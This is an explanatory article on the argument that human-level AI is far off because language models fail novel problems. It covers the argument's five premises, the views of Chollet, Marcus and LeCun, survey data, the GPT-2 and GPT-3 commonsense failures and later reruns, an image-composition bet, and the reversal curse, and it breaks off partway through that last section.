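# Arguments for long AI timelines from failures on novel problems, and how they fared

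## The argument from failure and its five premises

The argument from failure concludes that artificial intelligence (AI) as general as human intelligence is many years away, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get certain problems wrong. The argument took shape around 2018 and 2019. Its best-known advocates are François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who all have doubts about language models but disagree about what should replace them.

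### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, that predicts how a text continues. Developers split the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During training, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write an answer, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers don't program in grammar or arithmetic, so the model acquires whatever it has of them because they help to predict text.

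Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power while keeping its basic design. A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, by reinforcement learning, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It uses more time and computation per question than an ordinary LLM, and its answers are more often right.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as the point where machines learn as well as people or better. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes it as AI that reasons, and carries knowledge from one situation to another, as well as people do. The choice of definition matters because a system can beat an educated adult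 on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and still do badly on unfamiliar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions, finds that those based on performance can be so loose that existing systems already pass, while Chollet's, based on learning new skills, can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### The premises and how each can fail

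Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. The model fails task T.
2. The failure shows a missing ability, not a bad prompt or bad luck.
3. General intelligence needs that ability.
4. More scaling will not supply it.
5. Whatever will supply it is many years away.

Therefore AGI is far off.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. Scientific American mentions, for example, image generators that draw people with six fingers on each hand. Image generators are not LLMs, but the dispute about them is similar. Some researchers blame the mistake on too little data or computing power, and others on a basic inability of neural networks to generalize. A critic might conclude from such a picture that AGI is far off.

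Premise 1 is false if the picture came from last year's generator and this year's draws five fingers, even if the critic is right about what a six-fingered hand would show. Premise 2 is false if the generator gets the hand right whenever the user asks for an open palm seen from the front, and slips only on vague requests. Elicitation is the researchers' term for the prompts, settings and tools they use to get a model to show what it can do, and poor elicitation looks just like a missing ability until someone tries a better prompt. Premise 3 is false if drawing hands is a special skill; plenty of intelligent people cannot draw a convincing hand. Premise 4 is false if ten times as many training pictures fix the fault. Premise 5 is false if no number of pictures fixes it, but a programmer needs only a week to add a second program that counts fingers and rejects bad drawings.

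The premises also need different kinds of evidence. Anyone with access to a model can check premise 1 in minutes, but the result can quickly go out of date. Testing premise 2 requires experiments that vary the prompt and the problem. Premise 3 depends largely on what one means by intelligence, while premises 4 and 5 are forecasts. Even a long list of failures therefore directly supports only the early premises. To argue from those to premise 4, a critic needs either evidence that past scaling did not help or a theory of why scaling cannot help.

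Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered a theory of this kind to Live Science in 2025. He said current systems are large feedforward circuits, in which computation runs one way from input to output. He argued that these circuits represent some concepts so inefficiently that they must be enormous to capture them even roughly, "essentially as a glorified lookup table", and that the table has gaps. As an example, he noted that ordinary players can beat Go programs that everyone had considered superhuman. If Russell is right, scaling enlarges the table but never closes all the gaps, and systems will fail tests that fall in the remaining ones.

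Premise 4 also has a weaker reading, on which scaling could supply the ability, but only with an absurd amount of data or computing power. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave *Nature* an example (in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*) of a system that answers questions about a scene, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. When Mao attached a program that reasons by explicit rules, a tenth of the examples was enough, and a hundredth still gave 92%. This is good evidence that pure networks use data inefficiently, but it also shows that more data did supply the ability in this case. On the weaker reading, then, the argument must also show that the data or computing power will run out first. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford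 AI100 report*, the expert panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) took roughly that view in November 2026. The panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but found that it lacked new, high-quality data and judged the computing power for leading models too expensive.

Because the conclusion depends on all five premises, it is less secure than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% each, the chance is about 77%. A false premise would not show that AGI is near, because AGI could be far off for a reason that no test has yet revealed.

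If anyone with a certain ability would pass task T, failing T shows that the ability is missing, but passing T does not show that it is present, because a model may pass some other way, for instance by having seen the answer in training. A skeptic can therefore treat failures as evidence that the ability is missing and successes as inconclusive without contradiction. But the skeptic then needs a new task after every success, and if the original claim was that scaling would never get a model past T, that claim was wrong whether or not the model has the ability.

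### Three degrees of novelty

Most of the tasks in this dispute are deliberately new to the model in some respect, because an LLM has processed so much text that it may answer a familiar question correctly from memory. A model's training distribution is the range of examples it was trained on, and researchers call a problem outside that range out-of-distribution. "Novel" can mean at least three things here.

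A new instance is a problem of a known type with new details, such as a quadratic equation with coefficients that nobody has written down before. A student who knows the quadratic formula can solve it as easily as any other.

A new kind of task is a type of problem that the solver has never met. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third in a series of tests that Chollet began, puts an AI system into environments it has not seen before and compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. Knowing the answers to earlier environments helps little, because the player has to work out what is going on in each new one.

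A problem calls for a new method when no known method solves it. For centuries mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve every fifth-degree equation, as the quadratic formula does for quadratics. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists, and Évariste Galois then explained which equations do have such solutions, using ideas that grew into a new branch of algebra.

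These degrees of novelty don't correspond to levels of difficulty. A child can pick up an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, while generations of experts failed to solve the fifth-degree equation. Failure at one degree also doesn't imply failure at another. Proving a theorem is a familiar kind of task even when the proof takes a new method, so a model could in principle do well at research mathematics and badly at simple, unfamiliar games. Failure on new instances counts most against a model, because it suggests that earlier right answers came from memory and not from a general procedure. Failure to find new methods counts least, since most people never find one either, and a critic who relies on it has to do more to defend premise 3.

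It is often hard to tell which degree a test measures. The training text is too large for anyone to read, and a puzzle that its designer thinks is original may closely resemble one on an obscure web page. That is one reason to score a test on private problems, as *ARC-AGI-3* does.

### Chollet, Marcus and LeCun

François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created the programming library Keras and co-founded the ARC Prize, a competition built on his puzzles. He relies most on premise 3. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a model that cannot cope with an unfamiliar task lacks intelligence itself, not just one ingredient of it.

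The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relies most on premise 2. He thinks a fault in the design causes errors that others attribute to immature technology. He made this argument in *Deep Learning* (2018), before LLMs were widely known. The survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018) summarizes his criticisms, which include that deep learning needs too much data, cannot deal with hierarchical structure, struggles with open-ended inference and does not distinguish causation from correlation. Marcus proposed remedies including symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit rules and variables as in algebra or ordinary programming, and hybrids that combine symbols with neural networks.

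Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, relies mostly on premise 4. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he told the news agency AFP that nobody would get to human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasts this remark with company leaders' forecasts.

The three critics agree that something is missing but not on what it is, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Marcus wants to add symbols to neural networks. LeCun has called such neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to *Scientific American*. Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI* traces the dispute back to at least the early 2010s, when LeCun, Hinton and Bengio hoped that networks with many layers might do away with symbol manipulation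 altogether. Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, told *Nature* that adding a hand-crafted symbolic part is "probably a mistake", because methods that rely on more computation have repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge since the 1950s.

Their disagreement also affects premise 5, because how long the missing piece will take to develop depends on what it is. If Marcus is right, parts of it already exist in Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which combines a neural network with a symbolic system to solve competition geometry problems. If the missing piece is an architecture that nobody has yet made work, it could take much longer.

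The claim that LLMs alone will not reach AGI therefore differs from the claim that AGI is far off. Premises 1 to 4 are enough for the first claim, but the second also needs premise 5, for which the critics have offered the least argument. Chollet's best-known complaint is even in tension with premise 5. He said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by "five to 10 years", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents as a criticism of the industry's devotion to LLMs. OpenAI could have caused that much delay only if there was a faster route to AGI, and someone who believes there was may expect AGI fairly soon once researchers change direction.

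### How common the view was

Most academic researchers in early 2025 doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The usual evidence is AAAI (2025), the report of a panel of 24 researchers that Francesca Rossi convened as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The association also surveyed its community and received 475 responses. In the survey, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

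Live Science described the 76% figure as a verdict on scaling up LLMs, but Barfield reported that the association had asked about "current approaches", which covers much more of AI than LLMs. The 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body.

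Those who did answer on reasoning leaned toward Marcus's remedy. AAAI reports that 61.8% of them thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs. Of those who answered on physical embodiment, 75% thought it important for the future of AI research, although the chapter on embodiment found "no intrinsic obstacles" to building embodied agents that match people.

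The results also depend on who answered. About 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go to work for the companies betting on them, in which case a mostly academic sample will lean skeptical. The sample could also be biased the other way, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their own field. It also warns that answers shift substantially with the wording of the questions.

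Most importantly, the question about scaling didn't specify a date, so a respondent who expected the missing invention within two years and one who expected it next century could both answer "very unlikely". Responses are less dismissive in surveys that do ask for dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, a demanding standard related to AGI, by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how likely it was that more than half of its own panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that would happen. Most experts expected it to happen, and their median forecast was by 2050. These timelines are longer than those of company leaders, some of whom said in 2025 that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, but they hardly amount to a belief that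 AGI is out of reach.

Michael Wooldridge and Peter Norvig, who both worked on the association's report, also sat on the AI100 panel that found scaling near its limits in 2026. Constantin reports that the panel expected the next phase of AI to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Reasoning models already take more time to reason, so one can accept a version of premise 4 and still think that part of the next phase has already arrived.

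## Hand-picked failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what later models did with them

Early in the dispute, much of the evidence against LLMs came from single prompts that a critic had made up and a model had got wrong. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote the best-known collection. Their prompts call for knowledge that nearly every adult has, such as where your keys are after you leave them in a pub. The prompts bear on premise 1, that the model really fails, and premise 2, that the failure shows it lacks an ability.

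### Trophies, cookies and lost keys

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), Marcus examined GPT-2, an LLM with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time, so Marcus treated it as a test of the idea, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience.

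GPT-2 only continues text, so Marcus wrote the start of each passage and let the model finish it. In a passage that put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave the total as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". In a passage about leaving keys in a pub and going home, it said the keys were "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere".

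He also gave GPT-2 sentences about where a speaker grew up and had it fill in the language the speaker was fluent in. It correctly gave Greek for Athens and Italian for Rome, but of five other places it got only the Spanish city of Figueres right. It gave Creole for the Greek island of Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton. In another test the prompt stated that Delphi is in Greece, but three runs gave a man from Delphi three different languages: Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

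LeCun, then at Facebook, had dismissed the counting errors as a problem peculiar to numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus used the examples about places as evidence that the problem extended beyond numbers. He concluded that predicting words is only one part of understanding them, and that such poor results from so much data were "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". He thus moved from premise 2 to premise 4 based on evidence from one model.

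### Grape juice, a table and a bathing suit

A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In August 2020, Marcus and Davis reported in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that it had the same weaknesses. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

In one prompt, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half, although the obvious solution is to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. In a third, a defense lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his expensive French bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 had him wear the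 bathing suit to court.

Marcus and Davis attributed the first error to how LLMs learn. Stories in which someone with a cold drinks something he cannot smell tend to end badly. A system that has learned which words follow which will therefore write that the drinker dies, whereas a person would ask whether grape juice is poisonous.

The article printed six failures, but Marcus and Davis also published everything they had tried, with a warning not to use it as a benchmark. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 tests from about 80 distinct prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all of the prompts at two settings, which differed mainly in temperature, the parameter that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 0.7, his preferred value, it sometimes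 takes a less probable one. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

They called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and thrown out those the game handled well. The 45% success rate on the remaining prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-3 was right in general.

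The full list also shows that some of the failures depended on the temperature setting. At temperature 0, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half, but at the other setting it said to take the table apart, which the authors marked as a success. Asked what went wrong when a guest stirred lemonade with a cigarette, GPT-3 gave a sensible answer at temperature 0, but at the other setting it changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the failure in both cases. GPT-3 got the grape juice prompt wrong at both settings.

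### Missing ability or misleading prompt

A model that continues text cannot distinguish a test sentence from ordinary writing. The blogger Scott Alexander made this point about the Trenton example in *My Bet* in June 2022. Someone born in New Jersey is very likely to speak English, but people rarely announce in English that they are fluent in it. A writer who mentions growing up in Trenton and then claims to be fluent in a language probably means some other language, and Spanish is a good guess. When Alexander instead gave a later version of GPT-3 the start of a sentence about the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model completed it with "English".

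The lost-keys prompt has a similar problem. "My keys are now" suggests that the keys have moved, because few people would use "now" for keys still where they left them. The later GPT-3 completed the sentence by putting them in the speaker's purse. When asked directly where someone's keys are if she leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. In these two cases premise 2 looks false, at least for the later model, because it had the knowledge and the original prompts did not require it.

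Others found the same with the first GPT-3. *GPT-3, Bloviator* includes a version of the grape juice problem that GPT-3 got right after a preamble explaining that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine. This is weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt offered only two answers and a random guess would have been right half the time. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* gives a better test. It retries Marcus's GPT-2 examples in an imaginary conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as very smart and always correct. When asked about two plates with one cookie on each, GPT-3 had Hawking reply "Two, of course", and it handled the other examples well too.

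The writer Gwern Branwen, who had run similar tests more thoroughly, concluded from them that a sample of a model's output can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one. A bad answer may be due to the prompt, the settings or chance, and there are always more prompts to try. By this rule, no list of failures can establish premise 2.

Marcus and Davis had anticipated the objection and replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will produce the right answer, so the existence of a good prompt doesn't help a user who doesn't already know the answer. This is a fair point about usefulness, and it is compatible with Gwern's rule because the two sides define ability differently. For Gwern, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Marcus and Davis require reliability, which means being right on every repeat and close variant. In 2020, GPT-3 often met Gwern's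 standard for counting cookies but did not meet theirs.

Which of these meanings is correct affects the forecast. A model that has the knowledge but produces it inconsistently may need only a modest fix, such as more training on how to respond to questions, while a model that lacks the knowledge may need a new design. Taken strictly, Gwern's rule would mean that no one could ever conclude that a model lacks an ability, yet researchers do conclude this after enough varied and competent attempts to elicit it. Six failures, some of which disappeared at a different temperature, fall well short of that standard.

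### The reruns

Alexander mainly wanted to find out whether the failures had lasted. He gave nine of the GPT-2 prompts, word for word, to the improved GPT-3 of 2022 and judged five to seven of the answers right, depending on how strictly they were graded. In its answers, the trophies came to three, the cookies to four, and the speaker from Mykonos was fluent in Greek. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and saw no sign that it had.

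He then reran the six prompts from the GPT-3 article on a later model and scored the answers 4.5 out of 6. In the new answers, the drinker takes a cautious sip of his juice and the host takes the legs off the table. The answer about the lawyer earned the half point. It still has him wear the bathing suit, but now explains how he might apologize to the court.

Alexander described a cycle in these results. A company releases a model that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at something trivial and says the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model of much the same kind then does the task, and critics find a slightly harder one. Alexander claimed that Marcus's examples did not identify whatever LLMs lack. He didn't claim that the cycle refuted Marcus, since a better version of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked by matching keywords, could also have been free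 of every fault on a critic's list without being intelligent.

Davis and Marcus responded within days in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). They removed duplicates from the whole set and reran the remaining 80 prompts, counting 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a much smaller gain than Alexander's. Some answers had become worse. For a prompt in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, GPT-3 output the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but output five in 2022.

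Their criticism of Alexander's method is sound. He tested only prompts that the older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 prompts right. It will fail about 50 on the first run. If someone reruns those 50 on the same model, it will get about 25 right, and its score on them will seem to have risen from zero to 50%. Such a model would also get four or more out of six prompts right about a third of the time by luck.

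The gain over GPT-2 is unlikely to be luck, however. Marcus had reported that GPT-2 was about 20.6% accurate on a small benchmark of his own. If GPT-2 had about a one in five chance of getting each of the nine prompts right, it would get five or more right only about 2% of the time.

The rerun of the full set has weaknesses too. Davis and Marcus graded strictly, failing one answer about a soup bowl and a missing spoon only because it ended by suggesting a fork. They also observed that the new model gave far fewer bizarre answers and made subtler errors, which a count of successes and failures doesn't capture. The 2022 evidence suggests that absurd errors had become rarer while ordinary ones remained common.

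OpenAI released the next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. One of Alexander's readers gave it all fifteen prompts, with an added instruction to keep the answers short, and it got every one right. Premise 1, read as a claim about LLMs in general, had stopped being true of Marcus's published examples a little over three years after the first of them appeared.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered the argument from repairs in June 2022, before GPT-4 existed. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he accepted that the models were improving and had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He denied that this affected his main claim and gave several reasons.

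Marcus and Davis never had proper access to GPT-3 and relied on about 150 results they got through a favor. Marcus wrote that so few results can support a good hunch about a system but cannot guarantee that each example will hold up. He cared whether the general phenomenon recurs, not whether a later model fails on the same string of words. Their article had named several kinds of reasoning that GPT-3 got wrong, including biological, physical and social reasoning and tracking objects. He asked whether anyone would seriously say that a newer model had solved any of them.

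He also raised the possibility of contamination. OpenAI kept its training data secret, so it may have added his published examples, and a correct answer is not evidence of ability if the model saw it in training. Even without deliberate additions, larger training sets contain more of the ways people string words together. He argued that this improves a model's answers without giving it what he called a cognitive model of the world, an internal representation of things, people and causes that it could use to predict what happens next.

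Fresh examples were therefore the proper test. Researchers had recently found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's results on some benchmarks. The method failed the first time Davis tried it, on a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3's output stated that a new cow takes nine months to be born and gave nine months as the answer. But Davis (2022) noted in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that some responses to the cow prompts were correct or acceptable.

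Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would need no more than a day of unrestricted access to find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He allowed that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected Marcus to win.

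The reply is right about how to test an ability, but it also changes the claim being tested. A later model can refute the claim that "GPT-3 cannot track where your laundry is", but "A determined expert can find failures within a day" could remain true of a model that is right 99% of the time. Contamination can explain success on the published strings, but not the general rise that Marcus conceded for "any given example", which would include unpublished ones.

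Alexander questioned whether such errors show that a model lacks a component. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a small sample, but the comparison illustrates his point that poor scores on practical questions can also come from an immature system. A five-year-old has the same kind of brain as an adult and does the same things less well.

Konstantine Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, followed Marcus's recommendation with a stronger model. He tested GPT-4 on 21 simple reasoning problems, most of which he had made up. The rest were known puzzles he had altered to make them harder to recognize. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of them, and its explanations were worse than its answers, showing confusion about what follows from what and which things belong to a set. He rejected the comparison with careless human mistakes because people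 correct those when someone points them out. He would conclude that a person who persisted in mistakes like GPT-4's could not reason.

Of the hand-picked failures, the ones Arkoudas reported are the best evidence for premise 2, because contamination cannot explain them and because he examined how the model reached its answers. Still, twenty-one problems from one skeptical author cannot give a failure rate. Arkoudas also did not go on to argue for premise 4. He had little doubt that LLMs would keep improving, and he found the usual theoretical objections, such as the lack of a world model, too vague to settle whether an LLM could ever reason.

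When later models fix these failures, that also proves less than it may seem to. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, but added that even if it did, this would not show that the models were approaching AGI. Chess provides a precedent. As Alexander recalls, Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to find chess boring and prefer to write poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat a grandmaster but could not even play checkers. A task that seems to require general intelligence may turn out not to, in which case passing it is no more informative about AGI than failing it was.

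### The bet on image composition

Alexander's 2022 post began with images from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. He had found that it drew the right ingredients but combined them wrongly, and he guessed that a few months of research would fix most of this. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. Vitor wrote that the failure showed the system had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. They were disagreeing about compositionality, which is roughly the ability to combine parts into a whole according to the relations a description specifies.

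They bet $100 on five prompts, each of which named a scene and a style:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library whose shoulder is the perch of a raven that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space
- as pixel art, a cathedral with a farmer inside who holds a red basketball

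On June 1, 2025, the best available image generator would get ten tries at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. Gwern would judge if they disagreed.

In September 2022, Alexander wrote in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly, although Imagen would not draw people and he had to ask for robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, had ten of its workers check the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the llama's bell was on its tail, and none of them thought that the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim, which left the bet open.

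Alexander describes the later rounds in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Surge AI also judged the January 2024 round. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader scored Imagen 3 more generously than Alexander did.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Surge AI |
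| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander, 4 according to the reader |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander later thought the strict judges had been right, because the earlier generators had got some scenes correct by coincidence. He had expected success within a few months, but it took three years to get a result that nobody disputed.

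The result refutes Vitor's claim for these prompts, since GPT-4o drew them all and was not a general intelligence. It is less informative about premise 4, because the terms allowed any design of image generator, so a win could not show that scaling alone had made the difference. It counts more directly against premise 5, because companies found the missing ingredient, whatever it was, within three years.

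Marcus had stayed out of the bet, which he thought was stupid because developers can always produce extra training data for a known set of prompts. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), he granted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He asked it to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, and he found half a dozen clear failures in under an hour. He also reported that it was markedly better than DALL-E 2 and correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

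Alexander had also found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and admitted that he could not prove the comparison was right. Both men therefore agreed that the image generator could handle more parts than before but failed when there were too many. They disagreed about whether this failure is a difference of degree or a sign that something is missing.

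The skeptics' own tests give a better measure of the change. In November 2024, Marcus and Davis gave ChatGPT 17 requests for objects with unusual parts, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with no bridge. It had three chances at each, and they explained its mistakes after each failure. In *Don't Ride This Bike!* (2024), they reported that it got 13 of the requests wrong every time, only a slight improvement on 2022, and suggested that new technology might be necessary.

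Eight months later, Davis repeated all 17 in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He now counted 11 complete failures in 2024, and GPT-4o still failed only four of those. It also failed a new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible and correctly aligned. Davis called the system "very substantially improved" and found that most of the remaining wrong images were much closer to the target. The old requests had been public for years, so contamination could explain part of the gain.

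The next generation of models still made errors of this kind. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked a newer OpenAI image generator to remove a particular leg from a spider. It removed a different leg, though this was closer to the request than any earlier system had come.

### How much a failure and a repair should change one's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, shows how much these cases should change the probability of a wall, meaning that scaling cannot supply some ability that AGI needs. The starting probability here is 50%, because Alexander said in 2022 that he was close to 50-50 on a related question, whether larger networks would develop world models without a new design. The other numbers here are only illustrations.

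Suppose a critic finds a trivial failure in the current model. That is 90% likely if there is a wall, but it is also 80% likely if there isn't, because immature systems fail at many things. Multiplying prior odds of 1 by the ratio of these two figures gives 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The failure may look striking, but it raises the probability of a wall only from 50% to 1.125/2.125, or 53%.

Now suppose a later model fixes the failure within two years, which is 20% likely if there is a wall and 80% likely if there isn't. The odds of a wall fall to 1.125 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.28, and its probability falls to 22%. The fix is much stronger evidence than the failure was, because the probability of a fix depends much more on whether there is a wall.

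Marcus would dispute the 20%, because if developers can train on a published example, a repair is likely whether or not there is a wall. Raising the figure from 20% to 70% returns the probability after the repair to about 50%, where it started. Alexander and Marcus mostly disagree about this number. Testing the later model on unpublished problems of the same type can lower it again.

Ten independent failures, each with the same ratio of 0.9 to 0.8, would raise the probability of a wall from 50% to 76%. But a critic who keeps trying prompts until ten of them fail will have ten failures to report whether or not there is a wall, so the ratio for the whole list is close to 1 and the probability stays near 50%.

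A failure that lasts is stronger evidence of a wall. If a failure has an 80% chance of lasting through two years and several larger models when there is a wall, and a 20% chance when there isn't, then seeing it last raises the probability of a wall from 53% to 82%. One simple failure that survives scaling therefore supports a skeptic's case better than a hundred amusing ones that larger models fix.

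## The reversal curse and other simple rules that models failed to learn

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that an LLM trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn "B is A", and that this failure did not shrink as models grew. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?", but the models could answer only in the direction of the training sentence. The finding came from a controlled experiment rather than a few chosen prompts, and the missing rule was so basic that many readers saw a flaw in the models' design, as premise 4 requires.

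### Invented people and celebrity parents

The main experiment used invented people, so the models could not already know about them. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. Thirty facts appeared only with the name first and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 different wordings per order.

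When a question followed the order of the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 gave the right description for a name 50% of the time and the right name for a description 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%. It also assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same dataset, so training had not made the correct answer any more likely. GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters showed the same result, as did Meta's Llama models.

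A second experiment used real people. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then named each parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as success. That 33% should be compared with 100%, because every pair came from a question GPT-4 had already answered correctly. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

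This experiment is less conclusive than the first, because outsiders don't know which sentences GPT-4 trained on. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

### Why training works in one direction

Suppose the training text contains "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The film's title comes after "Daphne Barrington is the director of", so training adjusts the parameters to make the title more likely given the name. The model must also predict the name, but only from the words before it, which don't include the title. It never has to produce the name given the title, so training doesn't strengthen that association. Berglund and colleagues call the adjustment "myopic" because it improves only the prediction at hand, not other predictions that the same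 fact could support later.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that the reversal curse occurs in a simplified model, in which the learned associations form a table. Training on name-first sentences fills in the block of the table that links names to descriptions but leaves the block that links descriptions to names at exactly zero. Given a description, the model therefore scores the right name no higher than a wrong one, as GPT-3 did.

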